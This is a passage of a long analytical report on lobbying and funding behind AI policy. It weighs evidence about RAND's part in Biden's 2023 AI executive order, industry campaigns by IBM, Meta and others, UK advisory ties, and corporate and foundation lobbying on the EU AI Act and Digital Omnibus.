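Less than two weeks after his story on the companies' congressional fellows, Bordelon reported in Politico that the RAND Corporation had helped write the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. RAND took more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. In May 2024 he described a campaign led by IBM and Meta against strict AI rules, and quoted members of Congress who had become less worried about advanced AI. His story on the fellows could show little more than who worked in which office. The two later stories come closer to showing whether either side's money changed anything, because they deal with the text of a federal policy and the stated positions of lawmakers.

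### What RAND drafted

The dispute concerns section 4 of the order, which required companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training plans, their safety tests, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it. The order set the threshold for most models at 10²⁶ computing operations, which by most estimates was more than any model then on sale had needed. Under the same section, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had to write guidelines on AI safety.

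Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised Bordelon's evidence in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Days before Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged that RAND was helping to draft it. RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and some colleagues had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4 of the order. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND in 2022.

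Bordelon also had a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concern about the organisation's AI work. Some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism, according to Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter. The recording is good evidence of unease inside RAND, but it proves less than the drafts do, because employees could be uneasy even if nobody had changed a recommendation to please a donor.

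The harshest judgment came from an AI researcher whom Bordelon did not name. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the researcher's charge that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have been helping officials carry out their own priorities. In the researcher's view, that turned technical assistance into an "influence operation." RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions, so he and the researcher disagree mainly about whether a think tank should do this.

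Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats that Open Philanthropy helps to fund, had no doubt that RAND should advise policymakers. "It is literally what we do," he told the technology site VentureBeat, and he complained of Bordelon's "conspiratorial tone." Nevo said his own centre had no direct part in the order. He also pointed out, in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, that AI companies had promised the White House months earlier to protect their model weights. That is a fair point about the weights, but those promises were voluntary, and the order made reporting compulsory.

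### The licensing proposal of April 2023

Alstott had wanted tougher rules than these. Bordelon had reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that on 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet." Hiday confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. But about 40 congressional staff is a wide readership for an unfinished draft, and the public had no way to know that a RAND scientist was behind the idea.

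Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks that same month and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Matheny could spend both grants as he saw fit. The first grant is unlikely to have led to the licensing plan, because a plan that had reached so many staff by 19 April must have taken some time to develop. Bordelon also described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, so the foundation more probably gave money to people who already agreed with it. Nobody has produced a message in which Open Philanthropy asked RAND for a particular clause, and Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

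The grants could still have mattered, because they could pay for the staff time that a usable draft takes.

Biden's order also stopped well short of the April plan, because it required companies to report what they were doing but not to get permission for it. Cruz found a closer match in Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and said that the order, signed six weeks later, contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. The testimony may have influenced the order, but RAND was in touch with the White House during the drafting, so Alstott may instead have recommended what he already knew officials were planning.

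### Bordelon on his own reporting

On 18 December Schreckinger asked Bordelon what was wrong with a think tank being close to government. Bordelon replied that Matheny and Alstott's move from the White House to RAND was not very unusual. He said people were bothered that both men belonged to an ideological movement with ties to the leading AI companies, and that one foundation was paying for a much wider network. He understood that Open Philanthropy usually attached few conditions to a grant beyond its subject.

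He did think the money had a "chilling effect." He said that experts in Washington who doubted the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so on the record, and that think tanks repeated one another. This would explain why his sharpest source on RAND was anonymous. The claim is very hard for a reader to check, because the people it describes kept quiet. A rough count of the experts who refused to speak, and of how many worked for the foundation's grantees, would have made it much stronger.

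Bordelon was more generous about motives than his stories might suggest, saying that even the critics believed most people in the network were "true believers." But he also said "one of the easy ways to explain" the money was that talk of the end of civilisation is a deliberate distraction from rules on privacy, bias and copyright that would soon cost AI companies money. Both can be true only if someone other than the believers is doing the distracting, such as an executive who finds their fear useful, and he named no such person.

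He also gave his own opinion that there was "just not enough evidence at the moment" for some of the fears. Many researchers thought so, and a reporter may too. But a reporter who has decided that the evidence is missing will naturally look for other reasons why people are afraid, and the ones he knew best were money and ideology.

Bordelon's story of 30 December reported that people were calling effective altruists a "cult." The newsletter had already mentioned the comparison, and Schreckinger had jokingly asked whether effective altruists were more likely to be found performing secret rites at midnight or messaging Eliezer Yudkowsky about thought experiments. "Obviously the latter," Bordelon said. It was fair to report an insult that people were using, but the word probably left a deeper impression on readers than any grant total, and Bordelon himself seems to have thought most of these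 people were sincere enthusiasts.

Bordelon also mentioned researchers who expect AI to develop like any other technology, in fits and starts, and to bring neither paradise nor doom. Their argument, he said, is "not getting a lot of money or attention." His own method contributed to the lack of attention, because reporters who follow money have little reason to write about people who have none. He was also unsure how much money backed a16z and others who wanted AI to advance faster, though he had an answer five months later.

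### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

The May 2024 story described a loose alliance of IBM, Meta, Nvidia, a16z, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. According to the passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, the alliance was "pouring tens of millions of dollars" into stopping strict safety rules and getting lawmakers to worry about China instead. The newsletter discloses that the center's sister organisation lobbies for such rules.

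IBM had ten full-time lobbyists working against licensing and against any rule that would force developers to keep their models closed, according to Transformer's summary of Bordelon's article. Nvidia, which had hired its first lobbyist only in late 2022, was disparaging a proposal to build controls into AI chips. The proposal came from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank with several Open Philanthropy grants, so industry money and Open Philanthropy money were directly opposed on this issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reported that a lobbyist named Mehlman had both IBM and a16z as clients, which is a weak sign of coordination because a busy lobbyist has many clients.

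IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, told Bordelon that his team had outmanoeuvred the safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington and knew less about how it works. Lobbyists rarely say this so openly, but they have good reason to claim victory because their employers pay them to win.

Bordelon's main evidence that the campaign was working came from two members of the House. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI and had signed the extinction statement in 2023. He now said that "maybe we should be scared," but that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before he could legislate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House task force on AI with Lieu, had talked for months with IBM and its allies. He called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic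 and no longer expected "an army of evil robots."

Other outlets covered the same lobbyists more gently. Axios reported that month that groups for smaller technology companies didn't want "to be left behind" and had big plans for Capitol Hill. ABC News carried an Associated Press report, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, though the full headline added "from a corporate perspective." In it, lobbyists described themselves as a source of information, and one from a trade group for Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM said of lawmakers, "They want to be educated." The complaint that journalists treat industry lobbying as normal applies more to this kind of article than to Bordelon's.

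### Which story shows an effect

The RAND story is the stronger of the two by the earlier test for an effect, which is whether an outsider's draft appears in the policy. Bordelon could name the authors, the section of the order and a donor whose funding amount was published, and RAND admitted the core of the story. His evidence that the donor influenced the draft is weaker, because he could not show that RAND would have acted differently without Open Philanthropy's money.

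He named the industry campaign's funders and gave an overall figure, "tens of millions," but no amount for each. He was much more specific about what they wanted than he had been with the companies' fellows. IBM opposed licensing and Nvidia opposed controls in its chips, so it is clear what they stood to gain. It is harder to see what Open Philanthropy gained from section 4. Cruz argued that the order protected established companies such as Anthropic, but the reporting duties fell on those same companies.

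The evidence that lobbyists changed lawmakers' minds is less convincing on inspection. Obernolte already doubted AI safety research in December 2023, when he and five other members of Congress wrote to NIST that findings in the field were "often self-referential." IBM may have reached him before then, but lobbyists evidently did not talk him out of worrying about AI in the spring of 2024. Lieu is a stronger example because his earlier alarm is on record, yet he asked for a specific threat and did not say that the danger was unreal. His request was reasonable after a year of general warnings, and Open Philanthropy's grantees ought to have been able to meet it.

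Senator Todd Young, who had a Horizon fellow in his office, told Bordelon that the more people learned about AI models, "the more comfortable they are" with the steps the government had already taken. If the foundation had hoped a fellow would persuade Young to campaign for new laws, it did not succeed. But the steps he was content with included Biden's order, to which RAND had contributed.

Lawmakers also moved toward alarm. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." His remark deserves the same weight as Obernolte's expression of calm, because each came from a politician after hearing from one side.

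The industry did not win every point either. In the week Bordelon's story appeared, Schumer, Young and their two colleagues published their roadmap for AI policy. They asked for $32 billion a year for research, which the trade association TechNet welcomed, but they also told committees to look into security mechanisms built into chips and to work out when developers should have to test a model before release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said he felt "betrayed," having feared that Congress would waste its one chance on extinction.

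The influence of a lobby that wants no new laws is hard to assess, because Congress passes few laws on technology anyway. Padilla could claim credit for an outcome that might have happened without him. Only RAND had a documented effect on policy, but the industry probably got the better result, since it never faced federal licensing and the order was soon revoked.

Koch-funded groups worked against Biden's order from the start. Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation*, a page listing the work of Koch's political network, shows that its foundation began a records investigation of the order two weeks after Biden signed it. In October 2024 the foundation asked the Commerce Department to withdraw a draft rule that would have put the order's reporting duties into practice. It objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry.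 Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and Americans for Prosperity praised the decision in *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so it doesn't prove Koch's influence. DeSmog, a site that mostly investigates opponents of climate policy, covered this part of the story in *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025).

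### What politicians did with the stories

The letter to NIST that Obernolte signed was written before the RAND story appeared, though it is often taken for the first official response to it. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) dates the letter 14 December. Three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote it because NIST's new AI Safety Institute was going to pay outside researchers. They wanted the institute to choose recipients on scientific merit, be open about its awards and brief them on the process.

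The six House members did not name RAND in their letter, and neither did Nextgov's report on it, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). But two weeks later DailyAI ran an article headlined *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). DailyAI had noticed that the letter linked to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example of weak research, and it attributed what it called RAND's "fearmongering" to Open Philanthropy's grants. The members had complained about missing evidence and missing peer review, complaints that would apply whoever had paid for the research.

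In July 2024 Cruz wrote to four federal agencies to ask which of their AI staff were paid by outside employers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. His letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published (2024), cites Bordelon's October 2023 story for the worry that such staff shape policy for their funders. Agencies do not have to report these arrangements to the government's personnel office, which leaves a gap in the records. Cruz also asked about both kinds of money, at least in passing, naming Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, alongside Moskovitz.

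But Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were steering the administration from the inside, and the committee titled its press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Cruz was blaming the companies themselves, though Bordelon had described a foundation with ties to AI companies.

Senator Cruz went further in his letter to RAND that September. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and counted all of its 2023 money as AI funding, although most was for biosecurity. He also presented section 4 of the order as a plan to control speech. His first request, for a detailed account of RAND's role in the order, was one any oversight committee could properly make. Others had more to do with his censorship theory, such as a request for a list of every federal grant or contract RAND had received on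 misinformation since Biden took office. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) shows that he also wanted a list of meetings.

Late in 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on American AI policy, naming the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Later, as the committee's chairman, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit he accused of using federal grants to promote state AI laws, according to *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

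No comparable inquiry into the campaign by IBM, Meta and their allies has come to light. Senators have raised other concerns about some of the same companies, unrelated to lobbying on AI rules. Josh Hawley demanded documents about chatbots that harmed children (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In February 2026, three Democrats asked regulators to examine deals in which Meta, Google and Nvidia hired away the staff of smaller rivals (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA*, 2026).

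The difference has several likely causes, and bias among journalists is not one of them. Lobbying Congress is legal and companies register it, but an outside group leaves no such record when it drafts a president's order. Cruz opposed the order, so he had little reason to investigate others who opposed it. Democrats ran the Senate until January 2025 and could have held a hearing, but IBM had lobbied their own colleagues.

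### Records from the Biden and Trump years

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government documents showing that Matheny, while at the White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the center with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged Trump to keep those limits.

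The documents show who hired whom, but they contain no sign that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked for the chip policy. The Examiner itself warned against assuming that donors had dictated anyone's views. The government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, which counts against Cruz's suspicion that outsiders were covering the cost, at least in this case. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

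By then a16z had the kind of access that had once worried people about RAND. The firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, was regularly "the first outside call" for senior White House officials weighing a move on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). In May, Fortune reported that Trump's advisers were close to reviving many of the Biden policies they had attacked. The administration now has a voluntary framework for testing AI models. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents behind it and reached an agreement in September, but the White House has since refused to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reporters can't yet use them to find out whether any company or investor supplied a draft.

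## Lobbying in London and Brussels

Reporters looked for the money behind AI policy in Europe too. The best-known story in London was about effective altruists close to the prime minister, while almost all the reporting in Brussels was about technology companies.

### Rishi Sunak's taskforce

In September 2023, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Sunak, then prime minister, was about to host the first international summit on AI safety and had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study the most advanced models. Clarke reported on the role of people linked to effective altruism in this work and raised concerns about the Alignment Research Center, a government technical partner run by Paul Christiano.

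The links were on the public record, but the word "shaping" also implies that Sunak would have worried less about extinction without these people. He had other sources for the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to The New Statesman (2026).

Just before the summit, a journalistic nonprofit called The Citizens published more detail in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which ran in Byline Times, a newspaper funded by subscriptions. A longer version, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), lists Clarke's article among its sources. The Citizens looked at both kinds of money. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that raised £130 million the year before from backers including Hassabis. Yoshua Bengio, the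 best-known scientist on the taskforce, directed a Montreal institute that had received $10 million from Google since 2016. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had helped the same institute get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy and had himself received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Christiano sat on the board of Ought, which received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's fund.

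This is a better funding story than most because it gives specific sums, but it treats its subjects unevenly. The headline named "the Spectre of Effective Altruism" but not Google. The story called Christiano an "evangelist" but said only that Bengio had a close relationship with a company. The Citizens printed no reply from any of the four men and did not say whether Krueger's money was a research grant, which would normally pay for students and equipment. The government department responsible did not answer its questions.

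Other writers treated the influence as proven. That December, Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with the help of Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Spiked is a British online magazine whose American arm has received money from the Charles Koch Foundation. From the other side of politics, AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites Clarke for the claim that existential risk became the central concern in 2023, and argues that it often overshadowed the harm companies were already doing.

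### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

The largest sum that reporters have traced in British AI policy came from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing. His foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021 to the think tank of former prime minister Tony Blair, according to *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, September 2025). Two of the reporters discuss the investigation in The New Statesman's *Who does the Tony Blair Institute really work for?* (2025). The reporters worked for the newsrooms Democracy for Sale, which sells subscriptions, and Lighthouse Reports, with support from a coalition of Latin American journalists investigating large technology companies.

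They interviewed 29 current and former staff and obtained government documents. The institute had more than 900 employees and a turnover of $145 million in 2023, while well-known British think tanks had incomes of around £4 million. A former senior adviser said Oracle and the institute were "inseparable" on technology policy. The organisations held joint retreats. Two employees recalled that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft reports.

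The reporters could also compare the institute's proposals with what the government did. In May 2024 the institute called for a single point of access to National Health Service (NHS) data and for a body outside the NHS to host it. After Labour won the election that July, officials gave the institute's health policy director a role in a working group on the NHS's ten-year plan, and the finished plan contained both ideas. In May 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, emailed the institute's "initial scoping work" on a national data library to his officials. The institute also paid Tom Westgarth's salary while he worked on the government's AI plan in Kyle's department, an arrangement much like the Washington fellows'.

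This is stronger evidence of influence than anyone has published about Sunak's advisers, but it doesn't show that Ellison bought a policy. The Wellcome medical charity, not Oracle, was to host the new health data service, and the institute's spokesperson said it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests." Blair takes no salary and seems to have sincerely believed in AI's promise. But Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, so its interest in who handles government data is much easier to quantify than anything an effective altruist stood to gain from Sunak's summit.

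The two cases are only roughly comparable. Ellison funded enthusiasm about AI, and none of the documents concerns a rule meant to prevent catastrophe. In Dubai in February 2025, Ellison himself warned that superintelligence was coming sooner than people expected, then advised governments to unify their data. The stories also appeared two years apart for an ordinary reason. The institute's access became most valuable when Labour took office. After that, reporters drew on more documents and interviews to cover Ellison than anyone had to cover the taskforce, and they printed the institute's answers at length.

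Journalists kept writing about Clifford after Labour's Keir Starmer succeeded Sunak. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the department had not published all his interests while he advised Starmer on AI. A government spokesperson said he had agreed steps with the department's top official to prevent conflicts. He has since joined Anthropic, where Sunak also has a role. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee saw a "clear conflict of interest" in his plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* was angrier and called him the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. His job at Anthropic is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2023, when his known tie was to DeepMind's founders.

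### OpenAI's white paper

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts AI by how people use it. It bans some uses and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. Lawmakers therefore argued over whether the duties should fall on the company that builds the model or on the business that uses it for a high-risk purpose.

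*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that Time obtained under freedom of information rules. It describes a June 2022 meeting at which three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

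The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. Parliament gave the makers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the new category. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive.

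Perrigo's larger charge was that OpenAI's private lobbying contradicted the public calls for regulation Sam Altman was making on his world tour. The charge is partly fair. The white paper dates from eight months before Altman asked the US Senate to require licences, and a company can consistently want strict rules for future systems and light ones for GPT-3. But in May 2023 Altman was also warning that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now pointed out that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected to proposals to make them the legal minimum.

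Time belonged to Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI to businesses, and the magazine signed a content deal with OpenAI a year after the story. The story is one of the best on either side because it names the company, reports what it wanted, and compares that request with the text of the law. The only money involved, though, was OpenAI's own spending.

### How Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings

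Most of what is known about industry lobbying on the Act comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that opposes corporate influence over the EU and takes no money from companies or EU institutions. It raised about €980,000 in grants in 2023. Its *Who we are* page lists grants for 2024 that include €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, nearly €130,000 from George Soros's Open Society foundations and about €70,000 from Reset, which wants new rules to stop technology companies "profiting off public harm." Its donors thus have a policy interest, and the group itself wants lawmakers to keep technology companies at a distance, as they did tobacco companies.

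The group's best-known figures are that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 66% of those held by members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were with corporate interests. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion article by Vranken, one of the group's campaigners, used both. The table gives the underlying counts from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* and an earlier study, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). "Industry" includes trade associations. The table rounds to the nearest whole number, so two of its percentages are a point higher than the published ones.

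| Who held the meetings | Period | Meetings on AI | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | Up to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 130 (13%) |
| MEPs | 2023, up to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | About one in ten |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

For the MEPs, researchers used Parltrack, a volunteer-built tracker that collected every published meeting, and picked out the meetings whose title or related file mentioned AI in any language. They then used public information to sort the visitors by type. The method is simple enough for others to repeat, which is a strength in a campaign group's work.

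The meeting counts show who had access to officials, but not what anyone said or whether an official agreed. In 2023, Google alone had ten AI meetings with commissioners and their staff, only two fewer than all civil society groups together. The counts also put all businesses in one category, although businesses disagreed. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, would be counted as industry, but it advised its members against signing a Microsoft-backed lobby group's letter on general-purpose AI because leaving out the big models would push the duties onto smaller firms.

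Many lobbying contacts are missing from the data. Most MEPs could choose whether to report a meeting, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported none on AI. Assistants did not have to report meetings, yet one told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because they and advisers "do the drafting." The Commission publishes only the meetings of its most senior officials. Diplomats in the Council, where national governments negotiate, did not have to declare theirs. Nobody can check who held the missing meetings, but most probably involved companies that can afford an office a hundred metres from Parliament.

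The documents show more about influence than the totals do. While governments, Parliament and the Commission were negotiating the final text, Meta sent member states a 134-page table of each institution's version of the law. It put "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the negotiators' own document had the draft agreement. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" in which it asked them to regulate only the most capable models. Four days later, it became public that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as clear proof that Microsoft had inside information, which seems right, though anyone in the negotiations could have been the source.

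### Mistral and Cédric O

The hardest fight came late in 2023, over whether the Act should regulate foundation models at all, and Mistral, a European start-up, was at the centre of it. Former Meta and Google researchers founded the company in Paris in May 2023, and it raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its co-founding advisers. According to Vranken, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer with O in charge of EU relations. Vranken describes him as someone President Macron listens to.

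O argued that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. He started an open letter with the chairman of Airbus and a founder of a venture capital fund. The letter, from 150 European companies, warned of a productivity gap with the United States. France opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Germany and Italy joined it. In November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue, and the whole Act seemed in danger.

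Vranken credits O with a key role in the French position. This is plausible, since O was close to Macron and Mistral's position matched the government's. But the French government wanted a national rival to OpenAI, so it had reason to protect Mistral even without lobbying from a former minister. Corporate Europe Observatory also lists the company's American ties, including an investment by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Those ties weaken O's appeal to European independence, but they do not prove that he was speaking for Silicon Valley, because a small company facing new compliance costs has its own reason to oppose them.

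The December 2023 deal kept duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* judged that negotiators had severely watered down most of these duties and left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The deal still imposed more than Mistral and its allies had wanted, though far less than the campaigners had sought.

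### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

More than 1,000 organisations and individuals responded to an open invitation to take part in drafting the Code, and the EU's AI Office approved nearly 400. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were heavily outnumbered. The campaigners, working with the German group LobbyControl, replied that numbers were the wrong measure because model companies had their own workshops with the people leading the drafting. Everyone else submitted questions in advance through an app, could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got a workshop after the third draft, when little could still change.

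Here the campaigners were right not to judge access by numbers, as they had in their meeting counts, because a company with a private workshop has better access than 50 charities that attend a meeting but cannot speak.

They also found that the consultants helping the AI Office had business ties to the companies the Code would cover. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. A professor who studies conflicts of interest told them that such ties were not automatically a conflict but could still be a political problem. The consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments, and there is no evidence that they altered the text.

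The most specific finding is that Google and Microsoft asked member states, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The third draft of the Code made this change. The identical wording shows that the companies used a common text, which may have come from a trade association. They didn't get everything they requested, and Meta refused to sign even the final Code.

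In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), which compares the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and AI, with companies' lobbying papers. *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026), from the campaign group The Good Lobby, rates seven of the eight changes it examines as close to industry positions.

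Some of the Commission's proposals match the lobbyists' requests more closely than others. The trade association DigitalEurope had asked the EU to clarify that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, and the Commission proposed nearly that. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests to see their own data if these took "disproportionate effort." The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access, which the German government had also lobbied for. The campaigners themselves thought lobbying by insurers had mattered more than lobbying by technology companies on decisions made entirely by computer.

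The method is biased because it starts with what the Commission proposed and then looks for a lobbyist who wanted it. A fairer test would start with all of Google's requests and count how many the Commission ignored. Also, most of the examples concern privacy. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

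Nine companies and associations, including Apple and TikTok, rejected the campaigners' accusations when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited replies for *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

### Foundation money in Brussels

Reporting on the money behind AI risk concern in Brussels is sparse but began early. In November 2022, almost a year before Bordelon's story on the congressional fellows, Politico examined the Future of Life Institute's work on the AI Act. A summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, describes a three-person team, an office that opened in mid-2021 and money from Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Politico judged that the institute had influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of its arguments. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, called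 the team "rather pragmatic", though sometimes too worried about technology. The article also tied the institute to a "controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires", a tone similar to the one forum readers later disliked in Bordelon's story.

More is on record about The Future Society, a Boston-based nonprofit that works on AI governance. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* page, drawn from the EU's register of lobbyists, shows a total budget of €1.99 million in 2023. The largest donor was DALHAP Investments with €750,000, followed by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with €377,000 and the Future of Life Institute with €365,000. The Silicon Valley foundation runs donor-advised funds, so the original donor is unknown. Four people did the EU work part-time, the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists. The page lists seven meetings with senior Commission staff between 2022 and 2024,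 though one seems to be listed twice. Three took place in October and November 2023, at the height of the fight over foundation models.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl jointly run the LobbyFacts database, so they publish the names of these donors themselves, but they leave them out of their investigations. *Byte by byte* cites The Future Society twice as an expert source without saying who funds it, then argues that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech." *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute as a critic of the companies without mentioning the institute's donors, although the study closely examines a consultancy's clients.

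The campaigners' stated purpose is to expose corporate lobbying, and the safety groups were their allies on the AI Act. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Open Philanthropy appears among the campaigners' funders. The omission therefore has an innocent explanation, but the campaigners still did not ask the same questions about everyone who pays for lobbying.

Money explains much of the wider lack of coverage. Digital companies spent €113 million on EU lobbying in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Those totals include lobbying on all digital laws, not only those on AI, but The Future Society's entire worldwide budget was less than 2% of the 2023 figure. If reporters should cover lobbyists in proportion to their spending, those in Brussels were right to concentrate on the companies.

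Poor access is a less convincing explanation. The Future of Life Institute was not among the ten organisations with the most recorded AI meetings in Parliament, but the tenth had only nine, and a group of three could do a lot with fewer. Zenner worked for an MEP, so the data need not include his own meetings. The foundation-funded groups near the top, European Digital Rights with 11 meetings and AlgorithmWatch with nine, campaign mainly on present harms. European AI & Society Fund's *Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) shows that foundations outside effective altruism are also organising against the Omnibus, which they attribute partly to "intense tech industry lobbying." Few reporters have looked at those foundations' money either.

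Brussels has a well-staffed watchdog that gives reporters documents and statistics on corporate lobbying, but no equivalent for foundations. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises effective altruism's ideas and takes long-term risks seriously, but it does not trace the movement's funding. The trade press has recently begun covering the subject, and MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* is about which risks regulators will prioritise.

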